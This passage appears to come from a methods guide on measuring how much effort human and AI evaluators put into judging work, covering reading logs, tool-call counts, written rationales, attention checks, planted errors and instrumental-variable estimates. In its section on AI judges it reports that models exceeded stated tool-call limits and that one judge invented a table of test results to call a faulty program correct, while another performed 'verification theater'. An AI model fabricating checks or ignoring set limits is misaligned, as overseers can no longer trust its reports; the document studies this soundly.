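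The number of messages is much less informative. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed conversations from a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people answered questions with the help of a language model. On factual questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong. A replication found a larger gap, with averages of 3.6 and 5.8. On reading comprehension questions, conversation length had no clear relationship with accuracy.

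This doesn't mean that asking more questions made people less accurate. Someone who already knows the answer has little to ask, and a hard question can lead to both a long conversation and a mistake. Recchia and colleagues suggest that some people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. In their own experiment, which used specialist questions that few participants could answer unaided, short conversations didn't predict higher accuracy.

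### Gaps in the record

Evaluators may use tools that the study's software doesn't record. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes a trial in which participants had to stay off AI assistants for an assigned period, which lasted one day for the control group. A browser extension detected messages to ChatGPT, and participants also reported whether they had used any AI assistants. Among those who completed the final survey, 81% of the treatment group and 92% of the control group complied fully.

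These percentages leave out participants who dropped out, and more people dropped out of the control group. As a share of everyone assigned, confirmed compliance was about 70% in the treatment group and 68% in the control group. Some dropouts may also have complied, but the study can't confirm it.

Evaluation studies face a similar problem when one group isn't supposed to have AI assistance. A reader in that group may paste the ten-page report into her own chatbot, which would make the groups more similar than the researchers intended. An extension that monitors one chatbot in one browser would miss the use of another chatbot or a phone, so researchers should also ask readers about outside tools after the last verdict.

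Privacy rules sometimes make automatic logging difficult. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students used a well-being app and copied the number of active days from its activity log into a survey. This relies less on memory than an ordinary self-report, although students could still miscopy or invent the number.

The figures also show why average use can be misleading. Students' average use of the app fell only slightly, from 5.9 days in the first two weeks to 5.5 in the last two, but the share who used it at all fell from 96% to 76%. If the averages include students who didn't use the app, average use among those who did rose from about 6.1 days to 7.2. An evaluation study should report how many people used a tool at all, because a few heavy users can keep the average up while others stop.

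### Tool calls by AI evaluators

Software can log every tool call a language model makes, but a call doesn't always improve the answer. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, tested seven models under three conditions: no tool, an optional tool and a required tool. In one task, the models described 500 subjects taken from real chat logs, with web search as the tool. The table shows factual accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, for five of the models.

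| Model | Share of items searched by choice | No search | Search optional | Search required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral3.1-24B-IT | 0% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30% | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 32% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 56% | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Llama3.2-3B-IT | 100% | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

When search was optional, the Mistral model never searched, and it scored 0.70, the same as without search. When it was required to search, its score rose to 0.83. A researcher who compared only the first two conditions might conclude that search didn't help. This case is more extreme than the unused search budgets that Liu and colleagues found, because the model didn't search at all.

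GPT-5.5 searched on 32% of items, but its score was the same as without the tool. Wu and colleagues calculate that it could have scored 0.94 by searching on the right 39% of items. That is only slightly more searching, so the choice of items mattered, not the amount of searching. The 0.94 is an upper limit because the calculation picks the better of two results for each item after the fact. Some of the apparent gain will be random variation between runs, which GPT-5.5's settings allowed.

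Searching can also make an answer worse. GPT-OSS-120B already did well without search on 150 of the 500 items, and requiring it to search lowered its score on 48 of these. On a set of difficult arithmetic problems, the smallest model, Llama3.2-3B-IT, called a calculator 97% of the time and solved only 2% of the problems. When limited to calls on 20% of the problems, it solved 14%. Wu and colleagues found that it often failed to use the calculator properly, so its high call count reflected trouble with the tool rather than careful checking.

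When the evaluator is a language model, researchers can test directly whether a search or tool result changed its verdict by running the model again on the same item without that result. They can't do this with a person who has already read the result. If the model's answers vary from run to run, they need several runs with the result and several without it. This test would provide much better evidence of whether the model used what it found than a count of its tool calls would.

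Asking a model whether it needs a tool is a poor substitute for recording its tool use. GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after indicating that it didn't need help, and the models' assessments of their needs often differed from what the results showed. The models also frequently exceeded stated limits on tool calls, so researchers who want to enforce a limit need software that blocks further calls. These experiments tested models that answer questions, and the rates may differ for models that judge other systems' work.

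### Counts of reasoning tokens

A count of reasoning tokens, which Lin's study lacks, shows how much text a model generated before its verdict. Researchers should check the developer's documentation for their exact model version to learn whether the reasoning setting is a ceiling or a target. In either case, they should report the actual counts at each setting.

Models divide text into tokens differently, so 1,000 tokens from one model may not be the same amount of text as 1,000 from another. Researchers should count retrieved web pages separately, because a long page adds tokens without any reasoning by the model. A model can also generate thousands of tokens that only restate the report. Researchers can read a random sample of the reasoning text, if it is available, and mark the passages that test a particular claim. If the developer releases only the token count, researchers can show that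 the model generated more text, but not that it did more checking.

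## Written rationales, comprehension questions and planted errors

Logs of time and tool use record what evaluators did, but not what they noticed or understood. For example, two evaluators can keep the same page open for two minutes, and perhaps only one notices that its figures don't add up. To check this, researchers can read evaluators' reasons for their verdicts, ask them questions about the material, or plant errors in it and see who finds them.

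### What to count in a rationale

A *rationale* is an evaluator's written explanation of a verdict. Its depth can be defined by four counts: distinct considerations, passages cited, claims checked against a source or by calculation, and objections answered. The following two rationales are invented and concern the ten-page report on reminder letters.

> **Reader A:** The report is clearly written and covers the problem of missed appointments in depth. It explains why the problem matters, moves logically towards its recommendation and keeps a professional tone. The layout makes the main points easy to find. The evidence is convincing and supports the recommendation. I think a hospital manager would find the report very useful. It is strong work, and I consider it acceptable.

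> **Reader B:** Page 6 gives a 38% cut in missed appointments, but the trial's paper gives 3.8%. The savings on page 8 rely on the 38%, so they are ten times too high. Letters are cheap and might still be worth sending, but these figures don't show that they are. My verdict is "not acceptable".

| Count | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 82 | 48 |
| Distinct considerations | 4 (coverage, presentation, evidence, usefulness) | 3 (size of the effect, savings, cost of letters) |
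| Passages cited | 0 | 2 |
| Claims checked | 0 | 1 |
| Objections answered | 0 | 1 |

Reader A wrote far more and raised more considerations, but could have written all of it after a glance at the first page. Passages cited and claims checked are the most useful counts, because someone else can open page 6 and the trial's paper to see whether reader B is right. Two people who don't know the evaluators' budgets should do the counting separately, and the researchers should report how often the two counters agree.

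Rejections tend to get higher counts for the same effort. Reader B had an error to describe, but a reader who checks figures for an hour and finds them all correct may write only "the numbers are fine". The form should therefore ask every evaluator to list the claims they checked and what they found. Otherwise, a group that accepts more reports will seem to have worked less.

The caption-writing experiment in *When an AI Judges Your Work* shows that length can be a misleading measure of effort. The researchers told about half of the 208 writers that ChatGPT would grade their captions and told the rest that a person would. Writers who expected ChatGPT wrote longer captions (251 characters on average, against 229) in less time (85 seconds against 94). At equal length, both ChatGPT and human graders gave these writers' captions lower marks.

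An extra 100 characters was associated with about one more point out of 9 from the human graders, so length was somewhat informative about quality. But a change in working conditions made people write more without writing better. A larger time budget could do the same, because readers who have an hour may feel obliged to give the researcher a longer explanation and pad it.

### Reasons that come after the verdict

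A rationale contains the reasons an evaluator can give, which may not be the reasons that led to the verdict. For example, an evaluator who decided at minute 4 can search for a supporting passage at minute 13.

The reading log can reveal some of this. If a rationale cites page 8 but the reader never opened that page, the citation came from somewhere else. If she opened it only after selecting a verdict, she was probably looking for a justification. Software can record when she selected the verdict and typed each sentence, but she may have decided well before she clicked.

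Notes that an evaluator makes while reading are better evidence of the order in which she found things. However, having to justify a judgement can make people think harder, and note-taking takes up a much larger share of 5 minutes than of an hour. As with other checks, researchers can ask only a random half of each group for notes and justifications.

### Rationales from a chatbot

An evaluator can also paste the report into a chatbot, ask for reasons to reject it and submit the reply. The reply might cite six pages and answer three objections, making the evaluator's work look excellent. If the study allows AI assistance, this is a legitimate use of the budget, but the counts of pages cited and objections answered then measure the assistant's work.

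The caption experiment logged whether writers pasted text and how many characters they erased. Writers who expected ChatGPT to grade them pasted text into 20.1% of their captions, compared with 10.4% for those who expected a person. Both groups erased about the same number of characters. Captions without pasted text took nearly three times as long to write as those with it. Evaluators may likewise paste more if they know that an AI system will score their rationales for depth.

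Pasting is still an unreliable sign of AI use. The researchers recorded only whether a writer had pasted any characters, so someone who moved a phrase within their own caption would be counted as pasting. The same check would also flag an evaluator who quotes the report, and it would miss one who retypes a chatbot's answer.

Asking writers directly didn't reliably show who had used AI. Only 13 of the 208 writers said they had used a tool like ChatGPT. The researchers then offered $1 to anyone who correctly predicted whether AI-detection software would flag any of their captions, and 29 said it would. Of those 29, 13 had never pasted anything. Another measure, the paste record, showed that 26 writers had pasted text in at least 18 of the 20 rounds, but only half of them expected to be flagged. Because writers were paid to predict the software's result, someone could answer "yes" merely because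 they thought their style looked artificial.

One writer asked ChatGPT what a white umbrella in a photograph was for, then apparently wrote the caption themselves. An evaluator who uses a chatbot this way is checking something, which is usually what researchers want. To distinguish this from wholesale copying, researchers should save the pasted text itself and compare it with the report. They could also ask a few randomly chosen evaluators to explain one of their checks aloud.

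### Coding how AI judges checked an answer

When the evaluator is a language model, its written reasoning is easy to collect, and another model can classify it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) did this for judges of programming and visual logic problems. A stronger model, the proposer, answered each problem, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In some conditions the judge also read the proposer's defence of the answer, and in others it read the opinion of a critic, a model that had examined the answer and agreed or disagreed with it.

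Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, then read the judges' responses and filled in a questionnaire about each. It coded a response as *verification* if the judge did work of its own, such as tracing the program step by step, constructing a counterexample or solving the problem independently. It coded a response as a *shortcut* if the judge restated someone's claim as if that were a check, deferred to the proposer and critic because they agreed, or gave an unsupported verdict of a few words. The table gives the share of reviewed correct verdicts that showed verification.

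| Judge and type of problem | Answer only | Answer and defence | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, programming | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, logic | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus 4.5, logic | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B, programming | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B, programming | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

A critic is a form of assistance, so adding one increases the judge's budget, but the last two judges did less written checking when it was added. For gpt-oss-20B, verification dropped from 82% with the proposer's defence to 31% in a full debate, while the share of wrong verdicts barely changed, from 18.1% to 16.9%. According to Claude Opus's coding, the judge had mostly stopped checking, but someone who saw only the error rates could conclude that it had weighed the criticism and that the criticism made no difference.

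Elasky and colleagues conclude that these two judges treated the criticism as testimony to summarise. But in both cases the critic was also no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so paying closer attention to the criticism might not have helped much. With only five pairs of models, the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The percentages cover only correct verdicts, and checking was rarer among wrong ones. When gpt-oss-20B gave a wrong verdict, Claude Opus found some verification in 35% of responses with the proposer's defence and in none from the full debates. The programming sample had about 20 transcripts for each combination of right or wrong answer and right or wrong verdict, but correct acceptances greatly outnumbered correct rejections in the full set. The programming figures therefore don't estimate how often a judge checked across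 all its correct verdicts. They also don't measure how much it checked, because a single traced example can be enough to count.

No human has checked the coding, so Elasky and colleagues rely on the contrasts between conditions, which would still hold if Claude Opus were equally strict in every condition. It may not have been, because a judge that traces a program after a critic has done so can seem to be summarising the critic, while the same trace would look original in a transcript without one. This probably isn't the main cause of the drop, because the other three judges kept their high rates when a critic was present. A Claude model also gave the highest marks to another Claude model, which is a little awkward. Two people could code 50 of the transcripts in a few days to measure how closely they agree with Claude Opus.

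### Checks that exist only in the text

The transcripts also contain checks that can't have happened as the judge described them. In one, a program should have printed 1 when its input was 0, and the critic pointed out that it didn't. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, responded with a table of test cases in which the program has a special rule for 0 and prints 1. The program has no such rule and prints 4. The judge declared the program correct with 99% confidence. Someone counting the claims checked in this response would have included the made-up row.

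More diligent judges also made mistakes. Qwen3.5-35B, with verification rates of 94% or more, accepted a faulty program after working through the problem statement's examples and one trivial case, then ticking off a list of properties. Claude Opus called this "verification theater" because none of the examples was likely to break the program. After reading a critic's objection, Qwen constructed a new example and found the fault.

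In another case, Qwen3.5-35B rejected a correct program because of a bug that the preceding line of code rules out, and supported the claim with two traces that contradicted each other. Elasky and colleagues suspect that the prompt contributed by telling the judge to construct its own counterexample. A judge required to show evidence of checking can therefore produce that evidence without having checked.

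Written rationales can also understate effort. A model may work through a problem in reasoning that its developer hides, then give a one-line verdict, which this coding scheme would count as a shortcut.

For programs, researchers can deal with invented checks by running every test the judge claims to have run and counting only those that give the stated result. Letting the judge run the program is better still, because the log then contains the real output. For a written report, someone can open the cited page and redo the calculation. Redoing a check confirms that it gives the claimed result, though the judge could have guessed that result.

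### Questions that test reading

Comprehension questions don't depend on what evaluators choose to write. The sports question described earlier, with its hidden instruction to ignore the answer options, is an *instructional manipulation check*. Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko introduced the method in *Instructional manipulation checks* (2009) to find participants who don't read instructions.

In one of their experiments, 213 people said how much they would pay for a can of soda, which came from a run-down grocery store for some and a fancy resort for others. Earlier research had found that people pay more at a resort, but the full sample showed no such effect. Participants then took the check, and 46% failed it. Those who passed would pay an average of $3.04 at the resort and $2.05 at the store, while those who failed showed no significant difference. Inattentive participants had hidden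 the effect, and evaluators who don't use their extra time, search or AI assistance can hide the effect of effort in the same way.

People who failed the instruction check rated their motivation at 5.5 out of 9, and those who passed rated theirs at 5.6, so self-reports would have missed the difference that the check found. But passing a check on instructions doesn't show whether an evaluator reached page 8 of a report.

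A *factual manipulation check*, an objective question about the material in the experiment itself, comes closer. The earlier question about the year missing from the table on page 8 is an example. With four answer options, about a quarter of the readers who never saw the table will guess correctly. Kane and Barabas (2019) recommended asking such questions after measuring the outcome.

*Analyze the attentive and bypass bias* (Kane, Velez and Barabas, 2023) proposes a third method, the *mock vignette*. Before the experiment, everyone reads the same passage, typically about 140 words on a dull policy matter, and answers factual questions about it. In the paper's largest study, the experimental treatments shifted opinions by 0.28 standard deviations among people who got all three questions wrong and by 0.76 among those who got all three right. In another study, people who answered correctly spent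 an average of 68 seconds on a later text, and the rest spent 28.

Because the mock vignette comes before random assignment, the size of the budget can't affect who passes. Researchers can therefore compare attentive evaluators across budgets without making the groups less comparable. But the method measures general attentiveness, so it provides little evidence of whether evaluators used a particular budget.

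These checks differ in how much they change behaviour. In several samples, Kane and colleagues left out the mock vignette for a random subset of people, and the treatment effects were similar with and without it. Oppenheimer and colleagues ran a second experiment in which the check came first and people had to repeat it until they passed. The 50 of 144 participants who failed at the first attempt then behaved like everyone else, and would pay about a dollar more for soda from the resort. Repeating the check seems to have made them read more carefully. That makes repetition useful for improving attention but unsuitable for measuring how attentive people would otherwise have been. None of these experiments involved a long evaluation, so they don't show whether a mock vignette would make someone spend longer on a ten-page report.

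### Probes that get harder with the budget

To tell whether readers used the full hour or only 15 minutes of it, researchers need questions that require different amounts of work. The table gives three comprehension questions for the report. It assumes 600 words per page, an average reading speed, and three minutes to look up each cited trial.

| Probe | Work needed | Smallest budget that allows it |
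|---|---|---|
| What does the report recommend? | Read page 1 (about 3 minutes) | 5 minutes |
| Which patients did the survey on page 5 leave out? | Read to the end of page 5 (about 13 minutes) | 15 minutes |
| How many of the 12 cited trials counted missed appointments directly? | Look up all 12 trials (about 36 minutes) | 60 minutes |

The report must not contain the answer to the last question, or a reader could find it without opening the trials. Asking about a later part of the text isn't enough to make a question hard. Kane and colleagues mostly ordered their questions so that later ones concerned later parts of the passage. That works for 140 words, but a reader with a ten-page report can jump straight to page 10.

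The hardest probe should also ask about work that a careful evaluator would do anyway. But a reader who spends the hour redoing the report's calculations will fail a question about its citations, so it is best to write several hard probes, each covering a different good use of the time, and to check which ones each reader can answer.

Researchers should try out the hard probes on two groups before the study: people who stop after 15 minutes, and people who do all the relevant work under observation. Let *g* be the share of the first group who answer correctly, mostly by guessing, and *c* the share of the second. If a share *p* of the 60-minute readers in the main study answer correctly, the share who did the work is approximately

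*u* = (*p* − *g*) / (*c* − *g*).

Suppose *g* is 25%, *c* is 80% because some people forget or miscount, and *p* is 34%. Then *u* is 9/55, or about 16%. A researcher who treated the 34% as the share of readers who had done the work would count about twice as many as actually did. With 100 readers, the margin of error on *u* is about 17 points even if *g* and *c* are known exactly, so one hard probe can't measure low uptake precisely. Questions with more answer options would help, because fewer people would guess correctly.

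Access to an AI assistant can invalidate the grading. If an assistant can look up all 12 trials in a minute, a correct answer shows only that the reader asked it, not that she spent 36 minutes on the sources. So the people who try out the probes need the same tools as the evaluators.

Hard probes can also affect behaviour more than easy ones, because they reveal what thorough work looks like. Researchers should therefore ask them only after the last verdict, with the report closed, and only about the last report, which evaluators will remember best.

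### Errors planted in medical papers

A planted error tests something closer to the evaluator's job, which is to notice problems that nobody has pointed out. Medical journals have run the best-known experiments of this kind on their reviewers, including two at *BMJ*, a general medical journal.

*Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998) describes the earlier experiment. The researchers took a paper that the journal had already accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. They varied whether reviewers knew who the authors were and whether they had to sign their reports. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses, and this average ranged only from 1.7 to 2.1 across conditions.

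In the later experiment, *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) randomly assigned reviewers to a workshop, a self-taught package or no training. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, then analysed which errors the 607 reviewers had caught. Each of the three test papers had nine major and five minor planted errors, and between 418 and 522 people reviewed each one, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about the failings of peer review.

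Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33% of the total. They most often caught a flaw in how the trial randomised its patients. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection mentioned this flaw, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't.

Some reviewers may have noticed more errors than they reported, since one fatal flaw is enough to reject a paper and they had little reason to list eight others. But reviewers who rejected a paper listed more errors than the rest, whereas they should have listed fewer if this explained most of the low totals. A study that uses planted errors can reduce this uncertainty by asking evaluators to report every problem they notice, whatever their verdict.

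Lack of time is also an unlikely explanation. Untrained reviewers took an average of 108.5 minutes, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a review of such trials. At an average reading speed, they could read about 26,000 words in that time, several times the length of a typical medical paper. Most reviewers probably read the passages containing the errors but didn't recognise them as errors or didn't think them worth mentioning.

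### What a flat detection rate can mean

Suppose researchers plant an error in the ten-page report, and 30% of readers find it whether they have 15 minutes or an hour. That rate is the share of readers who inspect the faulty passage multiplied by the share of those who recognise the error, so very different behaviour can produce the same 30%.

| | 15 minutes | 60 minutes, no extra effort | 60 minutes, effort without skill |
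|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the passage | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| Recognise the error, of those who inspect it | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| Find the error | 30% | 30% | 30% |

In the last column, many more readers reached the passage with the larger budget, but the additional readers didn't see anything wrong with it. Giving them two hours would probably not help, whereas readers in the middle column might find the error if they used the hour they had.

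A process trace supplies the first row of the table by showing who had the passage on screen long enough to read it. Researchers can learn whether the others could have recognised the error by showing everyone the passage after the final verdict and asking whether anything in it is wrong.

| Passage in the log | When shown the passage afterwards | Likely explanation for missing the error |
|---|---|---|
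| Not opened | Recognises the error | Too little effort |
| Not opened | Still misses it | Too little effort, and too little skill |
| Open long enough to read | Recognises the error | Inattentive reading, or a decision not to report it |
| Open long enough to read | Still misses it | Too little skill |

The question is a strong hint that something is wrong, so people will do better on it than they would unprompted. Researchers should mix in some sound passages and see how often evaluators object to those. The main task needs the same precaution, because someone who complains about every figure will catch all the planted errors without checking any of them.

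The training trial at *BMJ* shows that detection can rise without much change in time. Both trained groups found significantly more major errors than the control group, according to a summary by ASAPbio, a non-profit organisation concerned with scientific publishing, but the gain had disappeared six months after the training. Trained reviewers took 116.9 minutes on average, about 8 minutes longer than the others, but times varied so much between reviewers that this gap could easily be due to chance. Detection most likely rose because training told reviewers what to look for, or what editors wanted them to mention. In an effort-escalation study, the detection rate among untrained evaluators can therefore stay flat even though the same people would catch more errors after a short course.

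Planted errors of graded difficulty make a flat result easier to interpret. They might be a total on page 1 that doesn't match its column, a contradiction between pages 3 and 8, and a figure that disagrees with its source. If longer time budgets help readers find the first two but not the last, they probably used the time to read and not to check sources. If almost everyone finds all three within 15 minutes, the errors were too easy to show whether readers used the rest of the hour.

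### How planted errors affect the evaluators

People who suspect they are being tested may read more carefully than usual. The 1998 experiment could check for this because one group of reviewers got the paper in the normal way and didn't know they were in a study, while another group got the same instructions but did know. The number of weaknesses reported didn't differ significantly between any of the groups. However, there were only about 44 replies per group on average, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

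Clumsy planted errors are riskier than readers merely knowing that they are in a study. A reader who finds an absurd total on page 2 may guess that there are more mistakes and start hunting for them. She may also stop trusting the report and reject it without reading on, in which case the planted error has reduced her effort. Errors that real authors make are less likely to cause either reaction, and researchers can often take them from earlier drafts or published corrections.

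A planted error also changes the right verdict. If the original report deserved acceptance and the altered one doesn't, verdicts on the altered version can't show whether opinion of the original has settled. Researchers should plant errors in separate reports of similar length and difficulty, mix those reports in with the others, and exclude them when analysing the verdicts. They also have to tell evaluators about the errors at the end, so that nobody leaves believing them.

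Even well-designed planted errors measure only part of what goes into a verdict. In the 1998 experiment, reviewers who didn't know the authors' identities had about half the odds of recommending rejection as reviewers who did, although both groups reported a similar number of weaknesses. The estimate is imprecise (the confidence interval for the odds ratio is 0.3 to 1.0), but it suggests that circumstances can change a verdict without changing how many errors an evaluator finds.

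## Estimating the effect of effort when only some evaluators used the budget

Suppose the reading log shows that most readers who had an hour for the ten-page report left after 12 minutes. The team wants to know what an hour of reading does, but if it compares only the readers who used their full budget, it loses the similarity between groups that random assignment created.

In the following example, each group of 100 readers has the same mix of people, and the time limit changes nobody's verdict.

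| Type of reader | Number in each group | Uses all of 15 minutes | Uses all of 60 minutes | Rejects the report, under either limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 20 | Yes | Yes | 80% |
| Steady | 40 | Yes | No | 50% |
| Hasty | 40 | No | No | 30% |

With everyone included, 48% of each group rejects the report, so the team correctly finds no effect. If the team keeps only the readers who used all their time, 60 remain in the 15-minute group, and 60% of them reject the report. Only 20 remain in the 60-minute group, and 80% of them reject it. The 20-point gap comes entirely from dropping the other readers, because using a full hour takes more persistence than using 15 minutes, and in this example persistent readers reject more often.

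Dropping people who fail a check made after the treatment is a common mistake. In *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019) confirmed that 59 articles and 36 dissertations had done this. Researchers sometimes defend the practice by showing that the same share of each group failed the check, but Aronow and colleagues prove that this isn't enough, because different kinds of people may fail in each group.

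They found an example when repeating a survey experiment by Press, Sagan and Valentino on public support for using nuclear weapons. Participants read that a nuclear strike had a 90% chance of success and that a conventional strike had a 90%, 70% or 45% chance. The original researchers had dropped everyone who couldn't say afterwards how the two options compared. In the replication, with 2,733 participants, 6.4% failed this check in the 90% condition and 7.5% in the 45% condition. Women made up 24.9% of those who failed in the 90% condition and 63.7% of those who failed in the 45% condition. Only about 40 people per condition can have failed, so these percentages are imprecise, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

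Excluding people who failed the manipulation check also changed the result. Without them, support for a nuclear strike rose steadily as the conventional option got worse. With everyone included, support was about the same whether the conventional strike had a 70% or a 45% chance of success. Aronow and colleagues consider the full-sample result stronger evidence for the original argument that the public has no firm taboo against nuclear weapons, because a moderate advantage was enough to gain people's support.

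In other studies, exclusion can create an effect. Varaine (2022), in *How Dropping Subjects Who Failed Manipulation Checks Can Bias Your Results*, had people read an invented news story about either economic decline or prosperity, then asked them which it had described. Their answers partly reflected what they already believed about the economy, so dropping those who answered wrongly would tend to leave more pessimists in the decline group and more optimists in the prosperity group. Varaine found that dropping them supported a hypothesis that is probably false.

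### Adjusting for reading time

A team that keeps all its readers but adjusts for reading time in a regression makes much the same mistake. Readers in the 60-minute group who stopped at minute 14 chose to stop, but some of those who stopped at minute 14 in the 15-minute group were hurrying to finish and would have read for 40 minutes given more time. The regression treats these readers as comparable because their times match, although they differ in persistence.

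Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, use an imaginary civics class that makes pupils more interested in politics to explain the problem. Pupils who are still uninterested after the class are unusually hard to interest, while uninterested pupils who never took it are more typical. A researcher who compares these two groups could wrongly conclude that the class discourages voting. This kind of bias can be any size and go in either direction.

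Montgomery and colleagues reviewed 75 experimental articles published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014. In 46.7% of them, researchers adjusted for, or selected people by, something the treatment could have changed. In about a quarter of the 75, researchers dropped cases on this basis.

A reader who finds a fatal error early may reject the report and leave, and the team would then drop her for not using her full hour. Mathur (2025), in *On the Statistical Analysis of Studies With Attention Checks*, explains that excluding participants can bias a randomised experiment if the outcome affects attentiveness, as it would here, or if something else affects both. Mathur suggests adjusting for variables that affect both, such as a reader's expertise. That helps only if researchers have measured those variables, and it doesn't correct the bias from readers who leave because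 they have found the error.

### When exclusion is safe

Excluding evaluators is safe if the budget can't affect who gets excluded. The simplest way to ensure this is to check evaluators before random assignment, such as with a mock vignette, though the result then applies only to those who pass. Researchers can also safely exclude evaluators after assignment for reasons unrelated to the budget, such as a power cut that hit both groups.

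For a check made after assignment, Aronow and colleagues calculate the range of possible effects among people who would pass under every condition. Suppose 90 of 100 readers pass in each group, and 45 of those 90 reject the report. At most 10 of the 90 would have failed under the other budget, so at least 80 would pass under both. Between 35 and 45 of those 80 reject the report (about 44% to 56%). The same range applies to both groups, so the effect could be anywhere from −12.5 to +12.5 percentage points.

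The range widens quickly as more people leave time unused. In the example with persistent, steady and hasty readers, 40% leave time unused in the 15-minute group and 80% in the 60-minute group. These shares add up to more than 100%, so there may be no reader who would use the full budget whichever group they were in, and the method gives no information.

It's reasonable to also assume that anyone who would fill an hour would fill 15 minutes. The 20 readers who filled the hour would then be among the 60 who fill the shorter limit, but nobody knows which 20. Anywhere from none to all of them might have rejected the report after 15 minutes, so the effect of the longer limit on them lies between −20 and +80 points. Aronow and colleagues' ranges for the nuclear weapons experiment were also too wide to distinguish the conditions, even though few people had failed the check.

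### Dividing the difference in verdicts by the uptake

There is a way to estimate the effect among users without dropping anyone. It starts with the intention-to-treat effect, which compares everyone as assigned:

Intention-to-treat effect = average outcome with 60 minutes − average outcome with 15 minutes

Uptake is the same comparison for effort, here the share of readers who go past minute 15:

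Uptake = share past minute 15 with 60 minutes − share past minute 15 with 15 minutes

If the larger budget changes verdicts only through extra reading, the readers who don't read longer contribute nothing to the difference between the groups. The whole difference comes from the readers who do, so dividing by their share gives the effect on them:

Effect among users = intention-to-treat effect / uptake

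This ratio is an *instrumental-variable estimate*. Researchers use the randomly assigned budget as an *instrument* to estimate the effect of reading time, which they can't assign directly. The method also assumes that nobody reads less because of the larger budget. That usually seems safe, but a reader who would have worked hard to finish in 15 minutes might put off the difficult pages when given an hour and then give up.

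Early work on instrumental variables relied on linear models of the outcome. According to *Labour by Design* (2022), a review of work by the economists Card, Angrist and Imbens, Imbens and Angrist showed in 1994 that without such models, the ratio is the average effect among people whose behaviour the assignment changes. For the ten-page report, these are the readers who stay past minute 15 because they are allowed to. The ratio doesn't measure what an hour would do for readers who leave anyway, who might gain more or less from it.

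### The 10% example

In the earlier example, a reader finds the one serious defect within *e* minutes with probability 1 − exp(−*e*/20). Suppose again that 10% of readers use their whole budget, whether it is 15 or 60 minutes, and everyone else stops at minute 12. The table gives the expected results.

| | 15 minutes | 60 minutes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 90% who stop at minute 12 find the defect | 45.1% | 45.1% | 0 points |
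| The 10% who use the full budget find the defect | 52.8% | 95.0% | 42.3 points |
| All readers find the defect | 45.9% | 50.1% | 4.2 points |

With 1,000 readers in each group, the 90% confidence interval for the difference between the groups, counting all readers, is about 0.6 to 7.9 points. A conventional test gives a p-value of 0.06, so many researchers would report no significant difference.

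A more careful team might use an *equivalence test*, which is designed to show that two groups are similar. The researchers decide in advance how large a difference would matter. They call the groups equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that distance on either side of zero, which is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level.

The interval of 0.6 to 7.9 points falls within the 10-point margin, so the team declares the verdicts stable. About 83% of studies like this one would reach the same conclusion, even though the readers who used the hour improved by 42 points.

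The test is a sound way to assess the effect of offering an hour, which is what the manager asked about. It is a poor test of the effect of reading for an hour, because a large study would almost always pass it. If only 10% of readers use the extra time and the others are unaffected, the groups can't differ by more than 10 points, even if the hour changes the verdict of everyone who uses it. A 10-point margin for the effect on those readers corresponds to a 1-point margin for the difference between groups, and this study's interval is far wider than that.

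The ratio gives the right answer on average, 42 points (4.2 points divided by 0.10). But dividing by 0.10 multiplies the uncertainty by ten. The 95% interval for the effect among users runs from about −1 to 86 points, so the results are compatible with no benefit from the extra time and with a benefit twice the real one.

The next table shows how this depends on uptake. In each row, the readers who don't use their full budget stop at minute 12, as before. The margins don't include any uncertainty about uptake.

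| Share of readers who use the full budget | Difference between groups | Margin of error for the effect among users, with 1,000 readers per group | Readers per group for a margin of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.2 points | 44 points | About 19,100 |
| 25% | 10.6 points | 17 points | About 3,000 |
| 50% | 21.1 points | 8 points | About 700 |
| 100% | 42.3 points | 3 points | About 110 |

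Analysis can't make up for low uptake. Adjusting for readers' backgrounds, measured before assignment, may narrow the interval a little, but raising uptake from 10% to 50% improves precision as much as recruiting 27 times as many readers.

### Assigning the extra time later

In the 10% example, dropping the readers who stopped at minute 12 would give the right answer, and a far more precise one. About 100 readers in each group used their full budget, and comparing them gives 42 points, with an interval of about 32 to 53. This works only because the same people would use their full budget whichever one they were given, but in most real studies more people will use a full 15 minutes than a full hour.

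Researchers can make the comparison valid by assigning the extra time later. They first give all 2,000 readers 15 minutes. When the time runs out, the software offers a random half of those still reading another 45 minutes and asks the rest for their verdict. Because staying until minute 15 is now checked before assignment, the team can validly leave out everyone who stopped earlier. If all the readers offered the extension use it, the study gets the narrower interval from the same 2,000 people.

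The result applies only to readers who are still working at the 15-minute limit. Because they paced themselves for 15 minutes, they may have read differently from people who knew from the start that they had an hour. Readers may also take the offer of more time as a hint that they have missed something.

### Effort that comes in degrees

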